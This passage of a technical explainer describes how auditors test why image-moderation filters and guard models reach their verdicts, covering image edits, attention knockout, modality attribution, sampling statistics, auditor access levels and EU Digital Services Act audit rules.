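| Uses people at prayer as a sign of hate | "Eid Mubarak" | 2.0 | −1.0 |

On the hateful meme, both filters' verdicts change from "unsafe" to "safe" when the auditor blocks the worshippers, while blocking control regions might barely move either margin. The auditor can correctly conclude that both verdicts depend on the region showing the worshippers. But the knockout removes everything in that region at once, including the people's identity, clothing and posture, so it can't show which of these each filter responded to or whether the caption played any part. Only the second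 filter labels the greeting unsafe, so the auditor can see that the filters differ before blocking anything.

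## Testing the same claim by changing the image

An auditor could tell the two filters in the last example apart by changing the caption, which requires no access to either model's internals. The auditor can also edit the flagged region of the picture and compare the margins before and after to test whether the verdict depends on the worshippers being there. An edit cuts off every route from the region to the verdict, including those through the vision encoder, but the result can depend heavily on what replaces the region.

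### Covering, blurring and repainting

Covering a region, or occlusion, fills it with one colour, often black or the picture's average colour. This removes everything inside the region but adds a patch with visible edges. If the patch closely follows the outline of people kneeling, its shape may still suggest them. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so fine detail disappears while colours and coarse shapes remain. A badge becomes unreadable, but a crowd may still be recognisable. Repainting, or inpainting, uses a generative model to fill the region with plausible content, such as empty pavement. The result looks more natural, but the classifier's verdict may change because of something the generator added.

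| Operation | What the classifier receives | What a changed verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Covering | The surroundings and a plain patch | The verdict depends on something the patch hides, or the patch itself matters |
| Blurring | The surroundings and the region's coarse shapes | The verdict depends on fine detail in the region |
| Repainting | The surroundings and new content | The classifier treats the old and new content differently |
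| Attention knockout | The original picture | The verdict depends on the blocked connections inside the model |

### An edit and a block on the same model

*Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) applied both kinds of test to Clef-flash, a model that answers a question about an image with a probability for each option and generates no text. A vision-language backbone with 9 billion parameters processes the image and the question, and a small network called the head attends to the backbone's output and computes the probabilities. Lee asked the model whether photographs of products such as bottles and pills showed a defect. The model's AUROC averaged 0.924 across products on MVTec AD, a public collection of such photographs, but was only 0.668 on a newer collection.

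Lee first hid all 256 image tokens from the head, and no decisions changed. Lee then divided each picture into an 8 by 8 grid and replaced every block that contained part of the defect with the matching block from a similar photograph of an intact product. This reversed the decision on 76.2% of the pictures in which the model had found a defect. Replacing the same number of random intact blocks reversed 3.4%.

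The head apparently draws on vectors that summarize the question, the options and the end of the input, and the backbone has already put image content into those vectors. Because this route is text-mediated, an auditor who ran only the block might have concluded that the model doesn't use the image. The backbone is a version of Qwen3.5, whose mostly recurrent layers leave few connections to mask, so editing the image may be the more practical test for such models.

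Lee also pasted defects into photographs of intact products. For objects, this raised the margin by 1.36 logits more than pasting in normal blocks from another photograph did. None of the controls rules out that the model reacts to unfamiliar patterns in general. The effect of replacing a single block also varied too much between products for Lee to establish it across them.

An edit and an internal intervention at the same location can also disagree because the content has moved. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this in two image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They used pictures with a misleading cue, such as a waterbird on a land background, and made a second version of each picture without the cue. They then ran the original picture but replaced the internal states at the cue's location, one layer at a time, with those from the second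 version. For layer $l$, they computed

$$W_l=\frac{z(x)-z_l^{\text{replaced}}}{z(x)-z(x^{\text{edited}})}$$

where $z$ is the logit of the class that the model originally predicted. If editing the picture lowers this logit from 6 to 2, and replacing the states at layer $l$ lowers it from 6 to 3, then $W_l$ is 0.75.

In the early layers, replacing the states at the cue's location reproduced most of the edit's effect. The replacement later came to have little effect and stayed that way in the following layers. This change came at a median of 57% to 66% of the network's depth, depending on the classifier and dataset. In 80% to 89% of cases, the cue's content had started to spread to other positions before then.

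The paper's subtitle, which states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", refers to removal from the internal states at one location. Editing the cue out of the picture counts as complete removal by definition, because the denominator of $W_l$ is the effect of that edit. In the transformer, the later layers may also get the cue from a global token that collects information for the classification and that the replacement did not change. The percentages therefore can't be applied directly to guard models, which usually pass patch tokens to a language model, but they are a reason to run both tests. If editing out the worshippers lowers a guard model's margin by 3 but hiding their image tokens from every other position lowers it by 0.5, the encoder may have copied their content into other tokens.

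### Random regions and the choice of fill

A large drop after an edit doesn't mean the auditor chose the right region. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, asked three experts to outline the parts of photographs that justified labels such as "diagonal" or "symmetric", which gave them 1,327 image-label pairs. They trained an image classifier on the labels, then blurred the outlined regions or filled them with the picture's mean colour. For comparison, they did the same to random areas of equal size, the whole image, and regions that a segmentation network predicted.

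| Region edited | Fall in logit, blur | Fall in logit, mean colour | Labels lost, blur | Labels lost, mean colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' outline | 1.02 | 2.03 | 10% | 21% |
| Random area of equal size | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2% | 3% |
| Segmentation network's region | 1.16 | 2.80 | 12% | 28% |
| Whole image | 2.31 | 4.08 | 26% | 76% |

Editing the experts' regions had five to six times the effect of editing random areas of the same size, so the classifier evidently used something in them. Editing the whole image had the largest effect, but that doesn't show which part of the image the classifier used. The segmentation network's regions also had a larger effect than the experts' regions, and about 39% of their area fell outside the experts' outlines. An auditor who keeps enlarging the region around the worshippers will usually change the verdict eventually, so the size of the drop is informative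 only when compared with the drop for other regions of the same size.

The result also depends on the fill. Blurring the whole image removed only 26% of the labels, compared with 76% when it was filled with the mean colour, probably because a blurred photograph still shows its layout. Lee found a similar dependence on the fill when ranking each picture's blocks by how much replacing them lowered the margin. On 150 pictures with defects, Lee measured how well this ranking separated defective pixels from intact ones, with a score of 0.5 meaning chance.

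| Replacement for each block | AUROC for locating the defect |
|---|---|
| Matching block from an intact product | 0.632 |
| Average of intact products | 0.568 |
| Blurred version of the block | 0.524 |
| Inpainting | 0.514 |

With blurring or inpainting, the ranking was not distinguishable from chance. An auditor who used only one of these might have missed that the decision depended on the defect. The closest equivalent of Lee's best fill would be a second photograph of the same scene, which is rarely available for moderation images. The auditor can at least use two or three fills and report the result for each.

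### When the edited picture is itself unusual

A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may behave oddly when a grey rectangle covers the middle of one, because the input differs from its training data. This difference is called distribution shift, and it can change the verdict even if the hidden content didn't matter.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) discuss this objection to their own experiments in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They trained classifiers on data with a deliberate shortcut, such as bird pictures in which the background usually matched the type of bird. To find the regions associated with the shortcut, they compared the classifiers' heatmaps with those of two other models, one trained on the same task with balanced data and one trained to predict the shortcut itself. They then divided each picture into 256 cells and masked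 32 that were associated with the task, associated with the shortcut, or chosen at random.

On the bird pictures, masking task cells lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, masking random cells lowered it by 8.7, and masking shortcut cells raised it by 1.3. The large gap between task and random cells suggests that the task maps found relevant content. But on pictures of skin lesions, random masking lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for the same type of network, more than the 2.5 points for task cells. Random masking also sometimes had the larger effect with a finer grid, which Achara and colleagues take as a sign of possible distribution shift. They add that masking the input does not show where shortcut information travels inside the model.

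The loss from random masking does not measure distribution shift alone, because some random cells in a bird picture will cover the bird. Even so, it shows why comparing the masked picture with the unedited one is not enough. Thirty-two scattered squares also create many more edges than one compact patch of the same total area. For the mosque meme, the control region should therefore match the flagged one in size, shape and fill.

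The auditor can also make the same edit in harmless pictures. If a grey patch changes many "safe" verdicts to "unsafe", the classifier is reacting to the patch itself. As a related check, Lee replaced blocks at the same positions in photographs of intact products. For objects, the margin fell by 0.17 logits more when the replaced block contained a defect than when it came from an intact product, so replacing a block at that position did not explain the whole effect.

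Attention knockout leaves the picture intact but puts the model into an unusual internal state, partly by renormalising the remaining attention weights. Changing the image has different side effects, so a large, region-specific drop under both methods would be hard to explain as an artefact of either one.

### Heatmaps and simple baselines

A platform might want to show a heatmap to a user whose picture it has removed. Editing the picture can test whether the heatmap reflects what the classifier used.

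*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a classifier for AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews, which customers might submit to claim a refund. For 200 photographs with a local AI edit and 60 fully generated images, the researchers blurred the areas that each map ranked highest and compared the fall in the detector's score with the fall from using a random map. Of seventeen maps, twelve did better than random on the edited photographs and eight on the generated ones. Two of the seventeen were simple baselines that ignore the detector, one highlighting the centre of every picture and one highlighting edges, and neither did reliably better than random.

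For the edited photographs, the researchers also compared each map with the area the editing tool was instructed to change. The table shows this overlap for four maps, measured as average precision over pixels. The occlusion map comes from hiding one part of the picture at a time. The region ensemble, the researchers' own method, combines three maps based on connected regions.

| Map | Extra fall in score compared with a random map | Overlap with the edited area |
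|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 | 0.466 |
| Centre of the picture | 0.037 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.462 |
| Random | 0 | 0.170 |

The centre map overlapped with the edited area about as well as the best real method, even though it contains no information about the detector. Occlusion overlapped much less but picked out areas that affected the score. A heatmap that covers the worshippers is therefore weak evidence on its own that a filter used them, especially if they are in the middle of the picture.

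These rankings also depend on the detector and the fill. An earlier version of the detector labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, which left hardly any detections to explain, and no map did better than random. When the researchers used the mean colour instead of blurring on that version, the advantage of their region-based maps changed sign. They did not repeat this check on the final detector, so the figures in the table apply only to blurring.

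Some shortcuts affect the whole image, so covering one region would not reveal them. The researchers' first model scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but this fell to 0.7254 once the generated images had the same file format as the real ones. The model had mostly learned to recognise how the files had been compressed, which affects every part of a picture. Saving an edited picture in a different format could therefore change a score by itself, so an auditor should save the original and all edited versions with the same settings.

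Lee's study gives the clearest evidence that a model can detect something without its attention showing where it is. The attention of Clef-flash's head located defects with an average AUROC of 0.391, worse than chance, while a map of the picture's centre scored 0.760. The attention score varied by product and was reliably below chance for eight of the fifteen and above it for one. A larger version with 27 billion parameters scored 0.549, still well below the centre map.

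The backbone's attention scored much higher, at 0.863, but this depended on the request. When Lee asked only whether the image showed the product, without saying that this was an inspection, the score fell to 0.271 on the same pictures. The image came before the request, so its tokens stayed the same and only the question's attention to them had changed. The maps also failed to predict which blocks affected the decision, even though the backbone's usually highlighted the defect. The rank correlation between attention to a block and the fall in margin when that block was replaced was −0.016 for the head and 0.030 for the backbone.

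Another option is to ask the model for the location. Lee added nine yes/no questions, one for each cell of a 3 by 3 grid. The highest-scoring cell overlapped the defect in 78.4% of the pictures, compared with 60.3% for always choosing the centre. An auditor could ask a guard model similar questions about a meme, but the answers would only suggest a region to test.

### Separating the picture from the text

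Editing the worshippers out of the picture tests how the picture affects the verdict when the caption stays the same. To find out whether the verdict depends on the picture, the caption or their combination, the auditor has to change both. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called counterfactual modality attribution.

The method first generates reference inputs, which are versions of the picture and text that are close to the original but receive a different label. One generative model generates changes to the picture and another generates changes to the text, and the classifier's scores guide the selection. The researchers accept a reference only if the new label remains after they add noise to the picture and reconstruct it several times. They then make all four pairings of the original or reference picture with the original or reference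 text.

Write $v(I,T)$ for the score of the original picture and text, $v(I)$ for the original picture with the reference text, $v(T)$ for the reference picture with the original text, and $v(\emptyset)$ for both references. The score is the log-odds of the original label, which for two labels equals the margin in favour of that label. The method divides the difference between the original and the reference into three parts:

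$$\Phi_I=v(I)-v(\emptyset),\qquad \Phi_T=v(T)-v(\emptyset)$$

$$\Phi_{IT}=\big[v(I,T)-v(\emptyset)\big]-\Phi_I-\Phi_T$$

$\Phi_I$ is the effect of restoring only the picture, and $\Phi_T$ of restoring only the text. $\Phi_{IT}$ is the interaction, the part that appears only when both are present. The three always add up to $v(I,T)-v(\emptyset)$. To get percentage shares, the researchers divide each part's absolute value by the sum of the three absolute values.

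The two invented filters from the earlier example show what this adds. Suppose that the auditor makes the references by hand, using "Eid Mubarak" as the caption and editing the worshippers out of the picture, and that the edit gives the same margins as the knockout did.

| Version of the meme | Filter that relates caption and people | Filter that treats people at prayer as a sign of hate |
|---|---|---|
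| Original picture and caption, $v(I,T)$ | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Original picture, new caption, $v(I)$ | −1.8 | 2.0 |
| Edited picture, original caption, $v(T)$ | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Edited picture, new caption, $v(\emptyset)$ | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| Image part, $\Phi_I$ | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Text part, $\Phi_T$ | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Interaction, $\Phi_{IT}$ | 2.9 | 0.0 |

The two filters look quite different in this test, although knockout could not distinguish them on the hateful meme. The interaction makes up almost three quarters of the first filter's total, and the image makes up 97% of the second's.

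To check the method against known answers, Hasić and colleagues trained classifiers that had to use either the image or the text. The inputs combined a picture of a digit with a short text record. On 100 inputs per classifier, the method always gave the largest share to the correct input type. The average share was 87.7% for the image in the image-based classifier and 88.5% for the text in the text-based one. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates out the interaction, identified the correct input type every time too.

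The researchers then planted shortcuts. In the digit pictures, a small marker in the corner or a particular line of text revealed the label in 2% of cases. In chest X-rays with written reports, a hospital's marker did so in 6%. Their method compares the three parts for each input with those for a reference group and flags unusual combinations. Its AUROC for separating shortcut-driven predictions from others was 0.987 for digits and 1.000 for X-rays, but the samples were very small, with at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-rays in each group. InterSHAP achieved 0.985 and 1.000.

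The method's clearer advantage is in locating the shortcut. The overlap between the edited area and the planted image marker (their shared area divided by their combined area) was 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays, compared with 0.56 and 0.15 for the best competing method. This helps an auditor who doesn't yet have a flagged region, though real shortcuts are seldom as compact as a planted marker.

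In moderation, flagging unusual cases can miss common shortcuts. A shortcut that affects 2% of inputs stands out, but if a filter classifies every picture of people at prayer as hateful, its reliance on the image may look normal for such pictures. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that legitimate inputs can also look unusual. They warn that an edit can change the label without producing an input that makes sense, and that the shares depend on the references. Using absolute values also hides whether a part supported the label or counted against it.

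Generating and testing the references takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 memes would take 12.5 to 20 hours, which is feasible for an audit but too slow for live moderation. The image generator would also need to handle memes, and it would treat a caption printed in the picture as part of the image unless the auditor separated the two.

### What can be tested on a closed service

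Image edits are most useful when a company offers its classifier only as an online service. An auditor then can't apply attention knockout or counterfactual patching, but can still submit an original meme and edited versions of it. If the service returns scores as well as labels, the auditor can also measure changes too small to alter the label.

Hasić and colleagues showed that their method can run on a closed commercial model. They tested it on Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a vision-language model, using 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph, a description and five possible answers. The model's service returned the probabilities of the first answer token, which the method needs. The average text share rose from 29.8% for the cases with the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for those with the longest, while the image share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. This is the expected direction, but the correlation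 with description length was modest (0.36). Nobody knows how much the model used each input, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shares are accurate.

According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company's moderation service accepts text and images and returns an overall flag, a flag and score for each category and, "when relevant", the input types that "triggered" each category. None of the response fields listed in the API reference, OpenAI's *Moderations*, gives a region of the image. The service can therefore attribute a category to the image without indicating whether the worshippers, the building or the printed words led to the result.

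Even the attribution to an input type is ambiguous. OpenAI's code library for developers describes the same field as listing the input types "that the score applies to". "Triggered" suggests that the input caused the flag, while "applies to" could mean only that the score covers that input. Neither description explains what the field contains when a picture and a sentence are hateful only in combination. For a meme with a printed caption and no separate text, the service receives only an image, so the field can't distinguish the caption from the photograph.

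An auditor can test this by making the four versions of the meme from the table above and comparing their scores for the relevant category. The auditor should first check that the category covers images, because otherwise an unchanged score would be uninformative. The auditor should also include control regions and submit all versions within a short period. OpenAI's guide uses the model name "omni-moderation-latest", which does not identify a fixed version, so scores collected months apart may come from different models.

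Suppose the score for hate falls from 0.90 to 0.20 when the auditor replaces the worshippers with pavement, but stays between 0.85 and 0.92 when the auditor replaces control regions. If other fills give similar results, this is good evidence that the service's score for this meme depends on the worshippers being in the picture. It doesn't show whether information about them reached the score directly from the image tokens or through text. The service might also combine several models, in which case there may be no single answer position.

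## What an auditor can claim from a knockout

Editing a picture can show that a filter's score depends on the worshippers, but to test a route inside the model, an auditor has to change the model's attention. The auditor chooses which regions, layers and reading positions to test, and can find an apparent effect just by trying enough combinations. Suppose an auditor tries 20 combinations, none of which matters, and each has a 5% chance of looking important. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks important is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The auditor should make these choices before running any tests.

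### Writing the plan

The plan starts with a claim that the results could contradict, such as "when this filter labels a meme unsafe for hate, the verdict depends on the image tokens that show the targeted people". The plan also states which memes the claim covers, who outlines the people, and how the outlines become image tokens, including any buffer and any shrunken copy of the picture. Whoever draws the outlines shouldn't know the knockout results.

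The main test should cover every layer. *VLA-Trace* describes an all-layer knockout as a measure of a pathway's global necessity. An auditor who also wants to test a narrower range of layers can choose that range using one set of pictures and test it on another.

The plan also has to assign every token of the prompt to a group. *VLA-Trace* separates the words of an instruction from structural tokens, such as line breaks and the markers that start and end a text. If a plan describes the tokens blocked from attending to the region only as "the text", a reader can't tell whether structural tokens could still relay the region's content.

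Finally, the plan needs a decision rule. For example, before reporting that verdicts depend on the region, the auditor might require that blocking it flips at least 20 percentage points more verdicts than blocking a control region, even at the low end of the 95% interval. To report that verdicts seldom need the direct route, the auditor might require an upper limit of 2% on the flip rate when only the answer position is blocked. These thresholds are judgements, and an auditor deciding whether to recommend withdrawing a filter might want stricter ones.

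### Controls

The auditor first hides the flagged region from the answer position alone, then from all later positions, which include the text, the later image tokens and the answer position. The auditor must then repeat each block on a control region in the same picture.

The control region should match the flagged one in size, shape and the amount of attention it receives. If the worshippers' tokens receive 30% of the attention in some head and a patch of sky receives 5%, blocking the sky would hardly show the side effects of renormalisation. Matching all three may be impossible, since a patch of sky that receives as much attention as a face is probably an attention sink. In that case, the auditor can report results for two controls, one matched in size and shape and the other in attention.

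An auditor should also run the same blocks on images that the filter labels safe, because hiding any group of people may push the model towards "safe", whatever the caption. The flip rate can't reveal this on images already labelled safe, but the margin can. If hiding the people lowers the margin as much in harmless holiday greetings as in hateful memes, the large drop in the memes is weak evidence that the model is responding to hate.

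The audit also needs a positive control: pictures whose verdicts are known to depend on a particular region. The auditor could paste a banned symbol onto plain backgrounds, add neutral text, and keep the pictures whose verdicts change from "unsafe" to "safe" when the symbol is edited out. Hiding the symbol from all later positions should then flip nearly all of these verdicts. If it doesn't, the mask may be faulty or the vision encoder may have copied the symbol's content into other tokens, and an unchanged verdict on a real meme would be very weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the hidden region.

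A mask can also block nothing. Osaka and colleagues count a knockout as applied only if it cut at least one connection from an answer position to an image token in the steps the model ran. This check matters for guard models that write reasons before the verdict. If the block is due to start after 64 tokens and the reply ends after 40, the mask has blocked nothing, and the auditor shouldn't count the verdict as having survived the knockout.

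### An invented audit of 200 memes

Suppose a filter labels thousands of memes unsafe for hateful content in one month. The auditor draws 200 of them at random, with at most one per template, and has people outline the targeted group in each meme.

| Tokens hidden | Hidden from | Verdicts flipped | Flip rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged region | All later positions | 124 | 62% (55% to 68%) |
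| Control region | All later positions | 18 | 9% (6% to 14%) |
| Flagged region | Answer position only | 0 | 0% (upper limit 1.5%) |

The intervals in the top two rows come from Wilson's formula. For an observed rate $\hat p$ among $n$ pictures, with $z=1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The decision rule depends on the difference between the flagged and control regions. Both blocks use the same pictures, so the auditor needs to know which verdicts flipped under both.

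| | Control block flips the verdict | Control block doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Region block flips the verdict** | 15 | 109 |
| **Region block doesn't** | 3 | 73 |

Only pictures on which the two blocks disagree contribute to the difference. With $b=109$ and $c=3$, it is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}=\frac{106}{200}=0.53,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=0.037$$

The 95% interval is 46 to 60 percentage points, well above the threshold of 20. An auditor who ignored the pairing would have got almost the same interval here (45 to 61), but the paired table also shows which flips were specific to the region. In 15 of the 124 memes, hiding the control region also flipped the verdict, so those flips may have had nothing to do with the targeted people in particular. The other 109 memes provide evidence specific to the region.

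The auditor should report intervals for the margins too. Suppose hiding the region from all later positions lowers the margin by 2.9 on average in the flagged memes, compared with 0.2 for similar regions in 100 safe pictures, and the positive control flips 48 of 50 verdicts. Then neither a general push towards "safe" nor a faulty mask would explain the result well.

### What zero flips can show

The answer-only block flipped none of the 200 verdicts, but that doesn't mean it never would. If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in 200 independent pictures is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% gives

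$$p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.015$$

So even if the block changed 1.5% of all such verdicts, an audit of this size would find no flips about one time in twenty. The 1.5% figure is a one-sided 95% limit, which is approximately $3/n$. The usual two-sided method gives 1.8%. For a filter that removes a million memes a month, 1.5% would be 15,000 memes.

| Pictures tested, with no flips | Highest flip rate not ruled out |
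|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits assume that the pictures are independent. Memes often reuse a photograph with different words, and a knockout may affect all versions of one photograph in the same way. Two hundred memes made from 20 photographs could carry little more information than 20 separate pictures, which would raise the limit from 1.5% to as much as 14%. The invented audit therefore takes at most one meme from each template.

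A block can also have an effect without flipping any verdicts. Suppose the answer-only block lowers the margin by an average of 0.20 more when applied to the flagged region than to the control region, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across the 200 memes. The 95% interval for this average is 0.16 to 0.24, so the direct route probably contributes something. The auditor can report that hiding the region from the answer position alone seldom or never changes the verdict on such memes, but not that the answer position receives no information directly from the region.

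### From results to claims

For roughly half of these memes, the all-positions block supports the plan's claim that the verdict depends on something the language model takes from the tokens showing the targeted people. The block left the other 76 verdicts unchanged, but that doesn't show that the filter ignored those people, since a slur in the caption might have been enough for the same verdict.

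Either route might be sufficient when the other is closed, so the all-positions result and the zero flips from the answer-only block don't show that the verdicts need the text-mediated route. The auditor can test this by hiding the region from all later positions except the answer position. If about 124 verdicts flip again, the direct route can't replace the text-mediated one. If hardly any flip, the filter can use either route without the other.

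Even this follow-up would test only which routes the model needs, and a model can use a route it doesn't need, as it apparently does in object recognition. Counterfactual patching has the opposite limitation. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues point out that a successful patch shows that internal states can influence a verdict, but that further interventions would be needed to show that those states are necessary. They add that a weak effect at one position doesn't rule out information spread over several.

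The table lists six claims an audit report might make and what each would need. The last column gives each claim's status after the invented audit.

| Claim | Evidence needed | After the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict needs this route | Blocking that route alone changes verdicts or margins much more than the same block on control regions | Not supported for the direct route; the others need the follow-up |
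| The normal run used the region | Patching the region's tokens with those from a suitable second picture moves the margin, and patching control tokens doesn't | Likely for the 109 memes with region-specific flips, but not tested by patching |
| Removing the content would change the verdict | Edited pictures with several fills, and the same edits on control regions | Not tested |
| The region was not used | No meaningful change in the margin under the widest block, patching or edits, with a working positive control and a stated upper limit | Not supported for any meme |
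| The reason was the right one under the policy | A person's reading of the policy, and tests that combine each picture with different captions | Not tested |
| The deployed filter behaves this way in general | A random sample of real traffic, run on the same model version, prompt and threshold, and repeated after updates | Supported only for that month's hateful memes, if the tested copy matches the live one |

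The claim that the region was not used is the hardest of these to support, because every method can miss a contribution. A careful auditor would instead report that any effect on the margin is probably smaller than a stated amount. Intervening on the model cannot settle whether the reason was right, because that depends partly on the policy.

These rates describe a group of memes, but a user who appeals a removal cares about one, and the auditor can run the test on that meme alone. If the model gives the same output every time, its verdict has no sampling uncertainty, but one control region isn't enough to show that an effect is specific to the worshippers' region. Blocking 20 or more control regions in the same picture would show whether the effect of blocking the worshippers' region stands out.

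### Access to the model

An auditor needs to alter the model's computation to run a knockout. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), distinguishes levels of auditor access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and receive outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities of possible outputs, which would be enough to calculate the verdict margin. White-box access includes the weights and everything the model computes from them. According to the paper, work on a model's internal mechanisms requires either white-box access or de facto white-box access, where auditors can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters.

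Seeing attention weights is therefore not enough to run a knockout. A company could let an auditor view the weights for every meme without letting the auditor set any of them to zero.

Anyone with suitable hardware can run the test on guard models with published weights, such as Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard. The results apply to the published model, but a platform may have fine-tuned its copy, written a different policy prompt or combined the model with other filters. To make claims about the platform's system, an auditor also needs to know about any such changes. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of information outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, code, training data and deployment details.

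When the weights are secret, the provider can apply the mask. Casper and colleagues describe two arrangements that would suit this. In one, auditors develop their test on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. In the other, they work in a secure environment at the company's premises, which the paper compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. A knockout audit needs only two logits per picture and condition, which should reveal almost nothing about the weights. The auditor has to trust that the provider applied the mask correctly. A sensible check would be to include positive-control pictures without telling the provider which ones they are.

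Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box access doesn't let auditors study input and output filters separately from the rest of a system. For example, if a chatbot refuses to discuss the mosque meme, an outsider can't tell whether a guard model blocked the picture or the chatbot declined.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access. It argues that this should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results show how the system behaves in practice and the method works for any type of model. That is a fair point against relying on knockout alone, since knockout tests a model in a state that users never encounter. The table of claims suggests that an auditor can submit pictures to the live service to test whether removing the content changes the verdict and how the deployed filter behaves in general, but needs internal access to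 make claims about routes.

### What EU audit rules require

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Commission can designate a service as very large if 10% of the EU population visits it monthly (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. Smaller services that use the same moderation filters don't have to undergo these audits.

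Article 37 of the DSA requires an audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the company must give auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer their questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. Its Article 5 extends access to IT systems, testing environments and personnel, and requires the company to provide the resources auditors need for testing. The regulation's introductory recitals mention staff who could operate a test environment for the auditor, which could include running an attention mask.

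The regulation doesn't mention model weights, though, and it gives auditors the access necessary for the audit. So an auditor who asked for a knockout would have to explain why checking a legal obligation requires one.

Neither Article 37 nor the delegated regulation calls for the kind of evidence a knockout provides. A knockout would still qualify as a test, because the regulation's definition covers measurements, experiments and other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls, which may include algorithmic systems, according to the recitals. They must run other tests only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or consider a test necessary. The recitals list content moderation systems among those that need particular attention. They suggest reproducing accuracy figures, using simulated environments and attempting adversarial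 attacks, all of which can be done by observing inputs and outputs.

Several of the general rules would suit a knockout audit well. The audit report must describe the methods, criteria and thresholds that the auditor set before starting, and any later changes. It must also justify the sample size and sampling method, and the recitals list stating the margin of error as an example of good practice. The plan for the 200 memes would meet these requirements with little extra work.

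Independence might be harder to arrange. The auditor may subcontract technical expertise, so an accounting firm could hire a research group to run the knockout. But under the recitals, earlier tests of a company's moderation systems, if done for the company's own purposes, can compromise an auditor's independence. A group that had helped a platform debug its filter might therefore be unable to audit it.

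*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) points out that the DSA sets no specific threshold for the strength of audit evidence. The delegated regulation requires only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leaves much of this to the auditor's professional judgement. The paper examines the first published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors. The auditors followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing staff and repeating a procedure to check that it works. Solarova and colleagues found inconsistent methods and a lack of technical depth on AI systems. To improve the audits, they propose simulating users and analysing the platform's responses, which is also a black-box method.

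EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reviews most of the reports from that round and finds little testing. In its report on YouTube, for example, EY describes checking that the recommendation system's documentation and code matched the published list of its main parameters. EY also states that it gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. A claim about why a moderation filter reached its verdicts would fall within what these auditors declined to assess.

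In the third round, in late 2026, auditors still left out some important areas. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that many declined to judge matters under investigation by regulators. KPMG, for example, did not judge TikTok's protection of minors or its tools for reporting illegal content, among other areas. Some auditors have been more critical. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not introducing site-wide age verification, and concluded that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough. Auditors can reach findings like these without looking inside a model, because the legal question is whether a safeguard works.

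A knockout could still help with one part of the DSA, the requirement that the largest services assess risks to fundamental rights. A filter that treats people at prayer as a sign of hate would be such a risk. Harmless captions such as "Eid Mubarak" would reveal this without a knockout. If the company then claimed to have fixed the filter so that it no longer responded to the worshippers themselves, a knockout with suitable controls could test that claim alongside a new set of pictures.
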